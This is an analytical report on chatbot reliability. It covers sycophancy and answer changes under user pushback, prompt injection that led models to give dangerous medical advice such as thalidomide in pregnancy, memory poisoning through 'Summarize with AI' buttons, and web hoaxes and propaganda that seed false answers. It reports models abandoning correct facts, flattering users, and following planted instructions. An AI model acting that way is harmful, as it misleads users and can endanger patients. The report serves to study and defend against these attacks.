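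In another test, the cities were fictitious and the prompt listed all their latitudes. The model changed its answer 17.2% of the time when that answer was shown and 33.2% when it was hidden, so the bias toward the visible answer stayed about the same. Because the context now contained everything the model needed, this suggests that the bias doesn't arise only because text in the context outweighs knowledge in the weights.

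The bias disappeared when the researchers credited the visible answer to a different model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when it was hidden (31.3%). The team concludes that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency. "Drive" may be too strong, since a model trained on human conversations could simply have learned that speakers usually stand by what they have said. But copying alone does not easily explain the result, because the answer was there to copy whether it was credited to Gemma or to another model.

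It also suggests that anyone who doubts an answer could try pasting it into a new chat as someone else's and asking what is wrong with it. The study doesn't show that this works in practice. It used multiple-choice questions, an adviser with a stated accuracy and models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview showed the same preference for a visible first answer, but a small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all.

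### How readily models abandon the facts

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. One suspected cause is training on people's preferences, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that such training could explain the weight Gemma gave to opposing advice. But sycophancy alone should also make a model overreact to agreement, which Gemma barely did, and hiding the model's own answer should make no difference, though it did.

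Making a chatbot warmer can have a similar effect. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to be warmer. The models then made more factual errors and affirmed more false beliefs. According to research summarised in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), sycophancy can also increase with model size and with training to follow instructions, and repeated objections make it worse.

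Financial Express describes a 2026 *Scientific Reports* study in which Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested whether repetition alone could change models' answers. They wrote 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated each one to models up to 50 times in the same chat. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but had accepted 18 by the fiftieth repetition. In 34 of 100 sequences, it went back and forth, for example rejecting a claim, accepting it and rejecting it again.

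The other models did much better, affirming from 12.3% of false statements (GPT-3.5) down to 0.08% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). If those percentages cover all 5,000 presentations, Claude affirmed a falsehood four times. Models were more likely to affirm false claims that had little written about them online, which fits the argument about birthdays, since the training data contains less to contradict such claims. Kelley lists the seven models in *Study*, the university's own account, and all of them predate the current generation by more than a year.

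The researchers also showed the models, in new conversations, replies in which a model had affirmed a falsehood. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek corrected every one. The models therefore still had the knowledge, as ChatGPT seems to have had when Kristi's friend showed it the hemlock again in a new chat. Unlike Tran's persistent errors, these errors came from the user's messages, not the weights.

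A more recent test, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, used newer pressure tactics and got worse results. UNESCO and University College London presented it at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and some endorsed false claims, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

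The report's most quoted figure is the share of changed answers that changed at the first disagreement, about eight in ten according to Global Issues. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* words it less precisely, saying that the models moved away from correct facts eight times out of ten when a user mildly disagreed. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under repeated challenge. If the models started at around 90%, they gave up between 34% and 39% of their right answers in all. They would have given up roughly three in ten at the first objection, which is still high for questions with settled answers but far below 80%.

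Whether a model keeps its answer also depends on how a tester exerts pressure. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had nine large models discuss topics with simulated users who were neutral, in favour or against. Almost all the models supported the scientific consensus on climate and evolution when asked directly, but in a debate some conceded to arguments against the consensus on those subjects and on vaccines. Two models were exceptions to the general pattern.

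Neither the climate challenge nor the repeated falsehoods can show whether a chatbot keeps a wrong answer after correction, because in both the user is always wrong. A chatbot that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. The climate researchers could also have tested how the models responded to correction, since the models gave plenty of wrong answers. When asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects, the models were right only 33.8% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing, so a model that kept its answers to those questions would usually stay wrong.

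### Disagreement that the user may not notice

Counting changed answers assumes that readers can tell what each reply claims. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how clearly models disagree with users who state something false. The researchers wrote false statements in five languages and gave them to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sometimes they asked directly whether a statement was true, and sometimes they mentioned it in passing while posing as a student looking for study material or a professor looking for papers.

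The models disagreed in 65.3% of their replies to the students and professors and raised no objection in the rest. In 29.4% of all replies, they mixed disagreement with praise or confirmation, and most models usually put the affirmation first. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave mixed replies 60.1% of the time. The models also objected less when the user attributed a false statement to a textbook than to a friend, much as Gemma gave more weight to an adviser with higher stated accuracy.

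A study with 300 people found that this kind of ambiguous reply may fail to correct a false belief. Suppose a user mistakes hemlock for wild carrot, and the chatbot calls this "a careful observation" before adding that some features could suggest a related species. A tester might record that the chatbot disagreed, while the user concludes that the plant is safe to handle. A chatbot's correction of its own mistake could fail in the same way. If it changes 30 amps to 15 near the end of a long, complimentary paragraph, the user may go on believing the first number.

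### Why one score is not enough

Many tests report a flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after an objection. A model that corrects 20 errors gets the same flip rate as one that abandons 20 right answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that the rate also depends heavily on what the user says. They tested eleven commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and replayed every conversation without the user's objection to see how often the answer would have changed anyway.

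Most of their questions were about whether an action was morally wrong or acceptable. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of answers that four models changed when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently or mildly disputed the answer without giving an alternative.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
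| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

GPT-5 mini looks the most sycophantic under one kind of objection and fairly steady under the other. Across the ten models in the main analysis, the rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. A single sycophancy score is therefore a poor predictor of how a chatbot will respond to a differently worded objection.

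Confidence also mattered in Huang and Zhang's study, which estimated it by asking each question 21 times. The effect of an opposing opinion was about 40 percentage points larger on questions where a model's answers were split than on those where all 21 agreed. But even on questions Sonnet 5 had answered the same way every time, it changed its answer 17.5 percentage points more often under an opposing opinion. Claude Opus 5 didn't change its answers in response to an opposing opinion on either kind of question.

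They also replayed conversations that contained one of the model's own less common answers. Nine of ten models readily returned to their usual answer, almost regardless of what the user said. This suggests two kinds of error that look identical in a chat. If the model would normally recommend 15 amps but happened to say 30, almost any objection may bring it back to 15, and the user may think their argument persuaded it. If it would say 30 every time, the user has to give it a reason to change.

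On arithmetic questions, some of the changed answers were corrections. One model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any new calculation. Adding a written derivation to the conversation could make a model less likely to abandon its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. A chatbot's explanation for choosing 30 amps may therefore make the error harder to correct, even if the explanation is poor.

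### Could a cure for sycophancy make models stubborn?

Developers can reduce sycophancy by training a model on conversations in which users make false objections and the model keeps its correct answer. If every objection in the training examples is false, the simplest thing for the model to learn is to ignore objections. A model that learned this would abandon fewer correct answers, but it would also fix fewer of its mistakes when users pointed them out.

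A hypothetical chatbot that initially answers 90% of questions correctly illustrates the problem. The last column shows its accuracy after a user has objected to every answer.

| Chatbot | Repair rate | Capitulation | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way easily | 84% | 50% | 53% |
| After training to resist | 50% | 16% | 81% |
| After more of the same training | 16% | 2% | 90% |
| After learning to judge objections | 84% | 16% | 84% |

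Psychologists describe this kind of choice with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well someone can tell two things apart and how much evidence they need before acting. In the first three rows, the chatbot tells true objections from false ones equally well, but requires more evidence each time. It judges objections better only in the last row. Yet a test that objects to everything scores the stubborn chatbot higher, at 90%, than the discerning one, at 84%. Kalai and colleagues find the same kind of bad incentive in exams, though there it applies to the first answer rather than the second.

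Some results fit a trade-off between keeping right answers and giving up wrong ones. In Lachenmaier and colleagues' maths conversations, GPT-4o usually kept its answers, right or wrong, while a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 readily changed both. But those models differ in many ways besides their training on objections. Phi-4 is a counterexample, since it mostly told good corrections from bad ones in Tran's trivia test. Some trade-off may be unavoidable when a user objects without giving the model any reason or evidence to evaluate, but users often provide more than that.

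Comparing finished models can't establish that training against sycophancy causes persistence. That requires measuring how often the same model corrects wrong answers and abandons right ones, before and after the training, with true and false objections to the same questions. Huang and Zhang mention a companion study that comes closer to this design by following 30 families of open models through training. However, it uses the moral questions, which have no agreed right answers, so nobody can classify a changed answer as a repair or a capitulation.

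*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chen and Lee, 2025) tests persuasion in both directions, on academic questions and on safety. GPT-4o's accuracy on the academic questions fell to 27.32% under sustained misleading arguments. Tan, Chen and Lee also trained a small Llama model on examples of both misleading and corrective persuasion. They report that it became better at resisting the first and accepting the second, which training it only to resist did not achieve. It is still reasonable to suppose that commercial chatbots trained to resist misleading arguments become less willing to accept corrections, but this result suggests that the trade-off depends on one-sided training examples, and that developers can avoid at least part of it by including examples in which the user is right.

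## Prompt injection in simulated medical consultations

The wrong answers described so far came from the models themselves or from mistaken users. A third party can also cause wrong answers by adding text to what the model reads. In an experiment published in December 2025, added text led chatbots to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a simulated pregnant patient. Most of the unsafe advice was still present two turns later, but by design the patient never corrected it.

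### Instructions and information in one text

A language model receives instructions and information in the same context, so it lacks the separation that lets a word processor display a letter without carrying out the requests in it. Even the labels that mark who wrote each message are part of that text. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the model knows but does not say* that models have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

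In prompt injection, someone puts instructions to a model in text that the model will be given to process. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to summarise a web page about wiring, not knowing that the page's author has added a line telling AI systems to recommend an oversized breaker. The software passes that line to the model with the rest of the page. The model should treat the line as material to summarise, but it may follow it instead, and the user sees only the recommendation.

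Security researchers often use the term "prompt injection" more broadly. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* classes attacks that users type themselves as "direct" prompt injection. In some medical experiments, the term also covers planted text that contains no instruction, such as an invented study, because it can change the model's advice just as a command can.

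Invented evidence may mislead models partly because of its style. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that gave false medical claims to 20 models. The models accepted about 9% of the claims when they were written casually, as in an online forum, and 46% when they were written like a hospital note. Mahmud Omar, one of the researchers, thinks models have learned to associate clinical language with authority without testing whether a claim is true.

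### Twelve patients and a hidden addition

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) reported the December 2025 experiment in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. They tested three small commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Jungyo Suh, a urologist at Asan Medical Center in Seoul, co-led the team. Five clinicians rated how harmful each unsafe recommendation could be.

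| Recommendation the attacker wants | Simulated patients | Harm level |
|---|---|---|
| Red ginseng | Diabetes; high blood pressure; an infection in pregnancy | Moderate |
| Red ginseng | Cancer; blood in the stool | High |
| Oxycodone | Severe cough; severe cough with fever | High |
| Oxycodone | Tension headache; dental pain | Extremely high |
| Meperidine | Depression, already taking a monoamine oxidase inhibitor | Extremely high |
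| Thalidomide | Nausea in pregnancy | Extremely high |
| Methotrexate and red ginseng | Pregnancy | Extremely high |

Ginseng is harmful mainly when it replaces or delays proper treatment. Oxycodone and meperidine are opioid painkillers, and meperidine can react fatally with monoamine oxidase inhibitors, an older type of antidepressant. Methotrexate, like thalidomide, can severely damage a fetus.

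Every dialogue had six turns. The patient described a complaint, the model assessed it, and at the third turn the patient asked for treatment. Before that message reached the model, a program added hidden text to it. In the milder scenarios, the text used details about the patient to make a remedy seem appropriate. In the most dangerous ones, it cited invented research reviews or clinical guidelines. Since the kind of text depended on the scenario, the results can't show which kind works better.

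Each model went through each scenario three times with the hidden text and three times without it, which makes 108 dialogues of each kind. At the fourth turn, when the model gave its main recommendation, the advice was unsafe in 102 of the 108 injected dialogues (94.4%). Without the hidden text it was unsafe in 4 of 108 (another passage in the paper implies only one), so the hidden text clearly caused the increase. However, the 108 dialogues are weaker evidence than 108 separate scenarios would be, because they repeat only 12.

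The other widely quoted figure, a 91.7% success rate in extremely harmful scenarios, seems to be mislabeled. Lee and colleagues report success in 33 of 36 dialogues for extremely high harm and 42 of 45 for high harm. But they rated five scenarios extremely high and four high, which at nine dialogues each makes 45 and 36 dialogues, respectively. The six failed attacks also fit the swapped labels, since three involved thalidomide and three involved patients with a cough or flu. The rate for the most dangerous scenarios should therefore be 42 of 45, or 93.3%.

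All six failures came from Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. Judging by the totals, it recommended the methotrexate combination to a pregnant patient every time. Lee and colleagues suspect that the refusals came partly from a filter that reacts to particular words, which an attacker might avoid by rewording the prompt.

### Two turns later

At the sixth turn, the injected recommendation was still present in 75 of the 108 dialogues.

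| Dialogues with hidden text | Unsafe at turn 4 | Unsafe at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 of 36 (100%) | 30 of 36 (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 (100%) | 31 of 36 (86.1%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 (83.3%) | 14 of 36 (38.9%) |
| Red ginseng, including the pregnant patient with an infection | 45 of 45 (100%) | 41 of 45 (91.1%) |
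| Oxycodone | 33 of 36 (91.7%) | 18 of 36 (50.0%) |
| Meperidine | 9 of 9 (100%) | 5 of 9 (55.6%) |
| Thalidomide or methotrexate in pregnancy | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 11 of 18 (61.1%) |

Manipulated answers continued in more than 80% of cases for GPT-4o mini and Gemini, but less than half as often for Claude 3 Haiku. Asan Medical Center's press release, *Most Commercial AI Systems Compromised by Malicious Attacks* (2026), and Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) incorrectly say the rate was above 80% for all three models. The hospital also calls the study the world's first systematic analysis of prompt injection in medical consultations, though Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues had already studied such attacks in cancer care in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology* (2024).

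The ginseng dialogues raise the overall figure. Without them, 34 of 63 injected recommendations (54%) persisted. The oxycodone result also needs adjusting, because models gave inappropriate opioid advice at the sixth turn in 10 of the 36 dialogues with no hidden text. The injection added 8 cases to those 10.

The 69.4% also includes the six dialogues in which the attack had failed at turn 4. Depending on what happened in those six, between 69 and 75 of the 102 successful attacks (68% to 74%) lasted to turn 6, so more than a quarter of the unsafe recommendations had disappeared by then.

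Lee and colleagues call the lasting recommendations "persistence", but the recommendations don't meet this report's definition, which requires a correction. The paper labels the fifth turn a "safety inquiry" and the sixth "follow-up advice", and leaves the example messages to a supplement. A question about safety gives the model a reason to reconsider, as Kristi's friend did when she asked whether her plant was poison hemlock, without informing it that the advice is wrong or supplying the right answer. The sixth turn only continues the conversation. The main results also leave out the fifth turn, so they don't show how the models answered the safety question.

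In Tran's trivia test, supplying the right answer worked much better than asking again. A patient who replied that thalidomide causes birth defects might therefore have got an immediate retraction, as the Reddit user did after pointing out the danger of mixing bleach with vinegar. But the patient would have been arguing against an invented clinical guideline that the model could still read.

At least two things could explain why the advice lasted. The hidden text presumably stayed in the context after the third turn, and so did the model's own unsafe recommendation, which alone can make a model less likely to change its answer. Researchers could separate these effects by deleting the hidden text after the fourth turn and leaving the recommendation in place. If the advice still lasted, the recommendation would be enough to sustain it, and an attacker would need access to the conversation only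 once.

A third possibility is that the hidden text told the models to keep to the advice, as an operator can tell a chatbot to keep to official guidance. Readers can't rule this out because Lee and colleagues published only a redacted example, to limit misuse. Researchers would also need to add real corrections to the dialogues to measure a repair rate, then compare it with the rate for wrong advice that the same models give without injection.

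That comparison would need careful controls, because medical advice can also get worse in conversations nobody has tampered with. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models with users who said they intended to treat themselves. Of the first replies, 26.4% were unsafe, but 71.6% of the conversations contained unsafe guidance at some point. An unsafe answer late in a conversation is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

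### Larger models and a compromised browser

In October 2025, Lee and colleagues ran a smaller test, using only the thalidomide scenario, on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were then among the most capable models. This time a program simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that added hidden text to the first message, and the dialogue continued to the fourth turn.

GPT-5 and Gemini recommended thalidomide in all five of their runs with hidden text, and Claude did in four of five. No model recommended it without the hidden text. Five runs per model are enough to show that the attack can work, but not to estimate how often. A model that recommended thalidomide only 55% of the time would still do so in every run in about one of twenty sets of five.

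The paper reports that the injected content lasted an average of 4.0 turns, the maximum possible, in GPT-5 and Gemini and 2.8 in Claude. Claude's average may be lower because the content appeared later, not because Claude abandoned it sooner. It first appeared at the second turn in three of Claude's successful runs and at the third turn in the other. If it then stayed until the end, it lasted three turns in three runs and two in the other, an average of 2.75. In Claude's unsuccessful run, the injected content appeared at first, but the model corrected itself without being told to. Again, the paper doesn't describe any turn as a correction by the patient.

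OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated either test on them.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker in these tests needs to change the patient's message on its way to the model, but does not need access to the developer's computers. Lee and colleagues suggest that a compromised browser extension or a third-party plug-in could do this. They argue that the threat is realistic but do not estimate how often it happens. The 94.4% measures only how often the model follows planted text, and the risk to patients also depends on how often such text reaches a chatbot.

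A browser extension that can rewrite outgoing messages can often rewrite the page too, so an attacker could use it to replace the chatbot's answer with a false one. Injection would still help the attacker more, because the model itself would answer the patient's follow-up questions in its usual style. Opening a new chat might not help, because the extension could add the injected text again. Using another device would be a better check.

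In the main experiment, the models received the hidden text as part of the patient's message, so they could not recognise it as a third party's. An attacker needs much less access to place text in a web page or document than to alter a patient's message, but that text reaches the model under a different label. The test is therefore closer to the experiments in which users supplied wrong answers than to an attack through a web page.

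Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tested 13 open models on their benchmark, *MPIB*, by placing unsafe instructions in either the user's message or a retrieved document. Depending on the model, 64.2% to 98.5% of answers were severely harmful when the instruction was in the message, compared with 1.6% to 64.1% when it was in a document. But more than half of each model's answers in the document test were at least moderately harmful.

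The two sets of questions came from different sources, so the position of the instruction may not explain the whole gap. The severe rates may also be too high, because a language model judged the harm and Lee, Jang and Choi counted its invalidly formatted verdicts as unsafe. These made up about 27% of its verdicts on the attacked questions. They also tested single questions and included a poisoned document in every case, so their results don't show how long a chatbot would keep giving the advice or how often a real search would find such a document. Planted text would last longest if the chatbot saved it in its memory.

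### Checking the advice separately

Warning a model about injected instructions does not always protect it. In *MPIB*, stronger instructions to put the operator's rules above retrieved text cut the rate of severe harm from 7.8% to 1.6% for one large Qwen model, but raised it from 64.1% to 71.9% for a small model trained on medical text.

One alternative is to have several models discuss a case, in the hope that they will catch each other's errors. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested two such systems on 591 questions from medical licensing exams. They added to each patient's record a passage arguing for a wrong answer, then counted how many previously correct answers changed to the attacker's choice. With Qwen, the attack succeeded in 28.7% of cases against a single model and in 26.8% and 21.7% against the two groups. With Llama, it succeeded in 52.2% of cases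 against a single model and in 60.9% against the one group tested. All the members of a group read the same planted passage, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

Sakib and colleagues then asked the models that had followed the planted claim to compare it with the patient's symptoms and test results. The models rejected it in 84% to 89% of these cases. They had enough medical knowledge to recognize most of the unsupported claims, but didn't apply it when the claims were part of the record they were using to decide.

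The team based a defence on this result. It separates a patient's findings, such as a fever or a test result, from judgments about them, such as a diagnosis or a recommended drug. If a judgment in the record may have influenced the decision, a model checks all the judgments against the findings. The software removes those that fail, and the system decides again. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against one of the groups.

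| Defence | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the instructions | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| PromptArmor, which looks for injected text and removes it | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Checking judgments against findings | 3.7% | 7.4% |

The new defence hardly affected accuracy on records without an attack. It worked less well on the written recommendations in *MPIB*, which are closer to what a chatbot's user would read. There it reduced the share of harmful answers from 26.5–33.3%, depending on the system, to 12.4–19.9%. The defence also treats the user's question as trustworthy, so it wouldn't necessarily stop malicious code in a browser from changing that question.

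Hauke and colleagues looked for signs of an attack in the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, a larger relative of the model in the confidence experiments. They used a second model to translate this activity into plain language, and a third to check either this description or Gemma's answer for manipulation. When planted text made Gemma leave illnesses out of summaries of hospital letters, the third model detected the attack in 49 of 50 cases from the description, but in only 2 from the answer. Two doctors who read a sample of the summaries also flagged almost none of them.

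The method worked much less well in another test, where planted text led Gemma to recommend the attacker's chosen drug in all 50 answers. The description exposed 7 of those attacks, and the answers exposed none. An operator that runs its own model could add this kind of check, but someone using a commercial chatbot sees only the answer.

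## Saved memories and planted web pages that steer recommendations

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that ordinary companies were trying to plant saved memories in chatbots so that the chatbots would favour them. Others publish web pages for chatbots to find in searches. Both are attempts to change which sources and products a chatbot recommends, but there is much less evidence that either has led to dangerous technical advice.

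### Buttons that ask a chatbot to remember a company

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's chatbot with a message already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the message asked for a summary of the page and then told the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source, or to cite it in future. If the chatbot saves this instruction in its long-term memory, the company has poisoned that memory, a technique known as memory poisoning, probably without the visitor noticing.

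The model receives the message as the user's own, so a rule against obeying instructions in web pages doesn't apply. One of the defences Microsoft lists for its assistant, Copilot, separates the user's instructions from outside content, which should help against commands hidden in a document. But a filter for suspicious requests seems more likely to catch a command that appears to come from the user.

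The researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind ("over 50" in the report's summary). The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples ask the chatbot to treat a website as an authority, while the most aggressive put a whole sales pitch into its memory. Free tools make such buttons easy to add.

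These figures cover only attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many chatbots saved the entry, or whether a saved entry changed any later answer. It demonstrates the method with a fictional website, which then appears in an assistant's list of saved memories. The report's story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud provider is also invented. Microsoft says that how well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

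The report's evidence therefore does not fully support its warning that "your AI assistant may already be compromised." But the researchers may have missed many attempts, because a button on a website doesn't have to appear in an email. To measure the effect, someone could ask two accounts that differ only in the saved entry the same questions and count how often each recommends the company.

### Why a correction may not last

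In an invented example, a homeowner clicks one of these buttons on the website of a company that sells portable generators, and the chatbot saves the company as a trusted source on home wiring. Weeks later the homeowner asks how to connect a generator to the house. The chatbot relies on the company's guide, which leaves out the transfer switch. This device stops the generator's current from flowing back into the power lines, where it can kill a repair worker. The homeowner has heard about the switch from an electrician and objects, so the chatbot corrects its answer.

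A tester would count this as a repair. But the correction is only part of that chat, and the software can add the saved entry to the context of every later one. If the homeowner asks again in a new chat, the model may receive the entry without the correction and give the same bad advice. If the chatbot also saved the correction, the model receives both and could follow either. A chatbot with a perfect repair rate could therefore make the same mistake in every new chat.

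This would look to the homeowner like an error in the weights, because starting a new chat doesn't fix it. A temporary chat without memories could help distinguish a saved memory from an error in the weights, and the homeowner could then delete the entry in the memory settings. Microsoft also suggests asking the chatbot to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. That might expose the entry, but the list of memories is a better place to look because the model still has the entry in its context when it writes the explanation.

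The prompts in Microsoft's report instruct chatbots to trust particular companies rather than to repeat false facts. They would lead to unsafe advice only if the company's own pages contained it, or if the chatbot also trusted other content on the company's site. Microsoft raises the second possibility because some of these sites have comment sections and forums, where anyone can post.

### An invented hot-dog champion

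Publishing a web page can influence chatbots without any access to their memories. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, wrote an article on his personal website ranking tech reporters by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself in first place. He invented the contest and some of the competitors. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write. Within a day, Google's Gemini, the AI Overviews in Google's search results and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Claude was not.

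Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data show practically no searches for the subject of Germain's page, so the page had little to compete with. The test shows that one page can supply a chatbot's whole answer when no other page addresses the question, but not that one page could outweigh thousands of others on a question such as whether to mix bleach with vinegar.

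In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it. He had also invented a ranking of traffic officers by hula-hooping skill. When the programme's host searched for it during the recording, Google's AI Overview still presented the officers as real.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title with an article saying she had won a later contest, but the chatbot continued to name him as champion. He thinks this was mainly because other pages now mentioned his claim, including the BBC article in which he admitted making it up. If so, exposing a hoax can add to the pages that lead chatbots to repeat it. The companies might also have become better at rejecting new hoaxes, though that wouldn't explain why the old one survived.

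### Two very different rates for the Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots through the web is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites have very few readers, with one English-language site averaging 955 visitors a month. This is partly why NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, thinks the articles are meant for AI systems.

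NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.6% of 450 answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no useful answer in 18.2%. In 56 answers, they linked to a Pravda article that contained a false claim.

A few weeks later, researchers from the universities of Manchester and Bern got a much lower figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times in the UK and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of these used it to support the claim.

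Most of the gap probably comes from what the two teams asked and how they scored the replies. NewsGuard asked about each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt written as if by a user who wanted to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral yes-or-no questions. Three of the 13 questions were about well-known claims that major news outlets had already debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine.

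Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim 5% of the time when the question is neutral, 25% when the question assumes the claim is true, and 70% when the user asks for help spreading it. It would score 33% with NewsGuard's mixture of questions and 5% with neutral questions alone. NewsGuard's published totals don't separate the three kinds, so they can't be used to work out how often chatbots failed on neutral questions. NewsGuard's examples do include such failures. When asked neutrally whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

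The scoring differed too. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim and only urged caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Alyukov and colleagues also told the chatbots to begin with yes or no, which leaves less room for an answer that neither confirms nor denies the claim.

Timing may have lowered the second figure further. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, which had been online for more than six weeks when Alyukov and colleagues ran their test, so chatbots that searched the web could find a rebuttal. In November 2025, the Australian university UTS (2025) described an informal retest of two of those claims. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both and linked to fact-checkers.

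Later tests produced results between these two. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, though the test covered false claims in the news generally, not only the network's. For the most recent test, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard. The test used claims spread by Russia, China and Iran, and left out the users who wanted to produce misinformation. Six chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time.

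| Test | Chatbots | False claims | How the questions were put | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 10 | 15 from the Pravda network | Neutral, leading and hostile | 33.6% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13 pro-Kremlin claims | Neutral, yes or no | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | 10 from the news | Not given in the summary | More than 28% repeated the claim |
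| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 15 from Russia, China and Iran | Neutral and leading | About 25% failed or gave a muddled answer |

The rows don't establish a trend, because the claims, chatbots and scoring all changed. The failures NPR reported include answers that were partly right. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

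Of these tests, only NPR's also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. The chatbots challenged a false claim more often than the first page of search results did, although the AI summaries above those results did so less often. A user who distrusts a chatbot's answer is therefore not necessarily safer with a list of links.

### Planted pages and missing pages

Alyukov and colleagues argue that the network has not succeeded in manipulating chatbots. They attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists. They reason that if flooding the web worked, the citations should appear for all kinds of questions. No Pravda citations appeared for the three well-known claims.

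Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), shows that all 34 citations came from five questions. Copilot accounted for 28 of the citations, and on three questions, including one about American biological laboratories in Armenia, it cited the network in all eight of its answers. The overall rate of 8% therefore averages over questions where a Pravda citation was almost certain and others where none appeared.

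Most of the false answers came from somewhere other than the Pravda sites. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, which was 13.5% of its own answers, yet it never cited a Pravda site. Its errors could have come from its weights, other pages or a guess, and the citations don't show which.

The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that millions of articles did little to change answers on well-covered subjects. It is weaker evidence that missing information is the cause rather than manipulation, because the two can work together. Germain's hoax needed both a subject that nobody had covered and a page written about it. Inventing a detail also creates a gap, because reliable sources will not have discussed something that never happened until the claim attracts attention. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that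 Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other outlets have covered the subject. Even if they are right about the network's intentions, a user who gets the false answer is equally misinformed.

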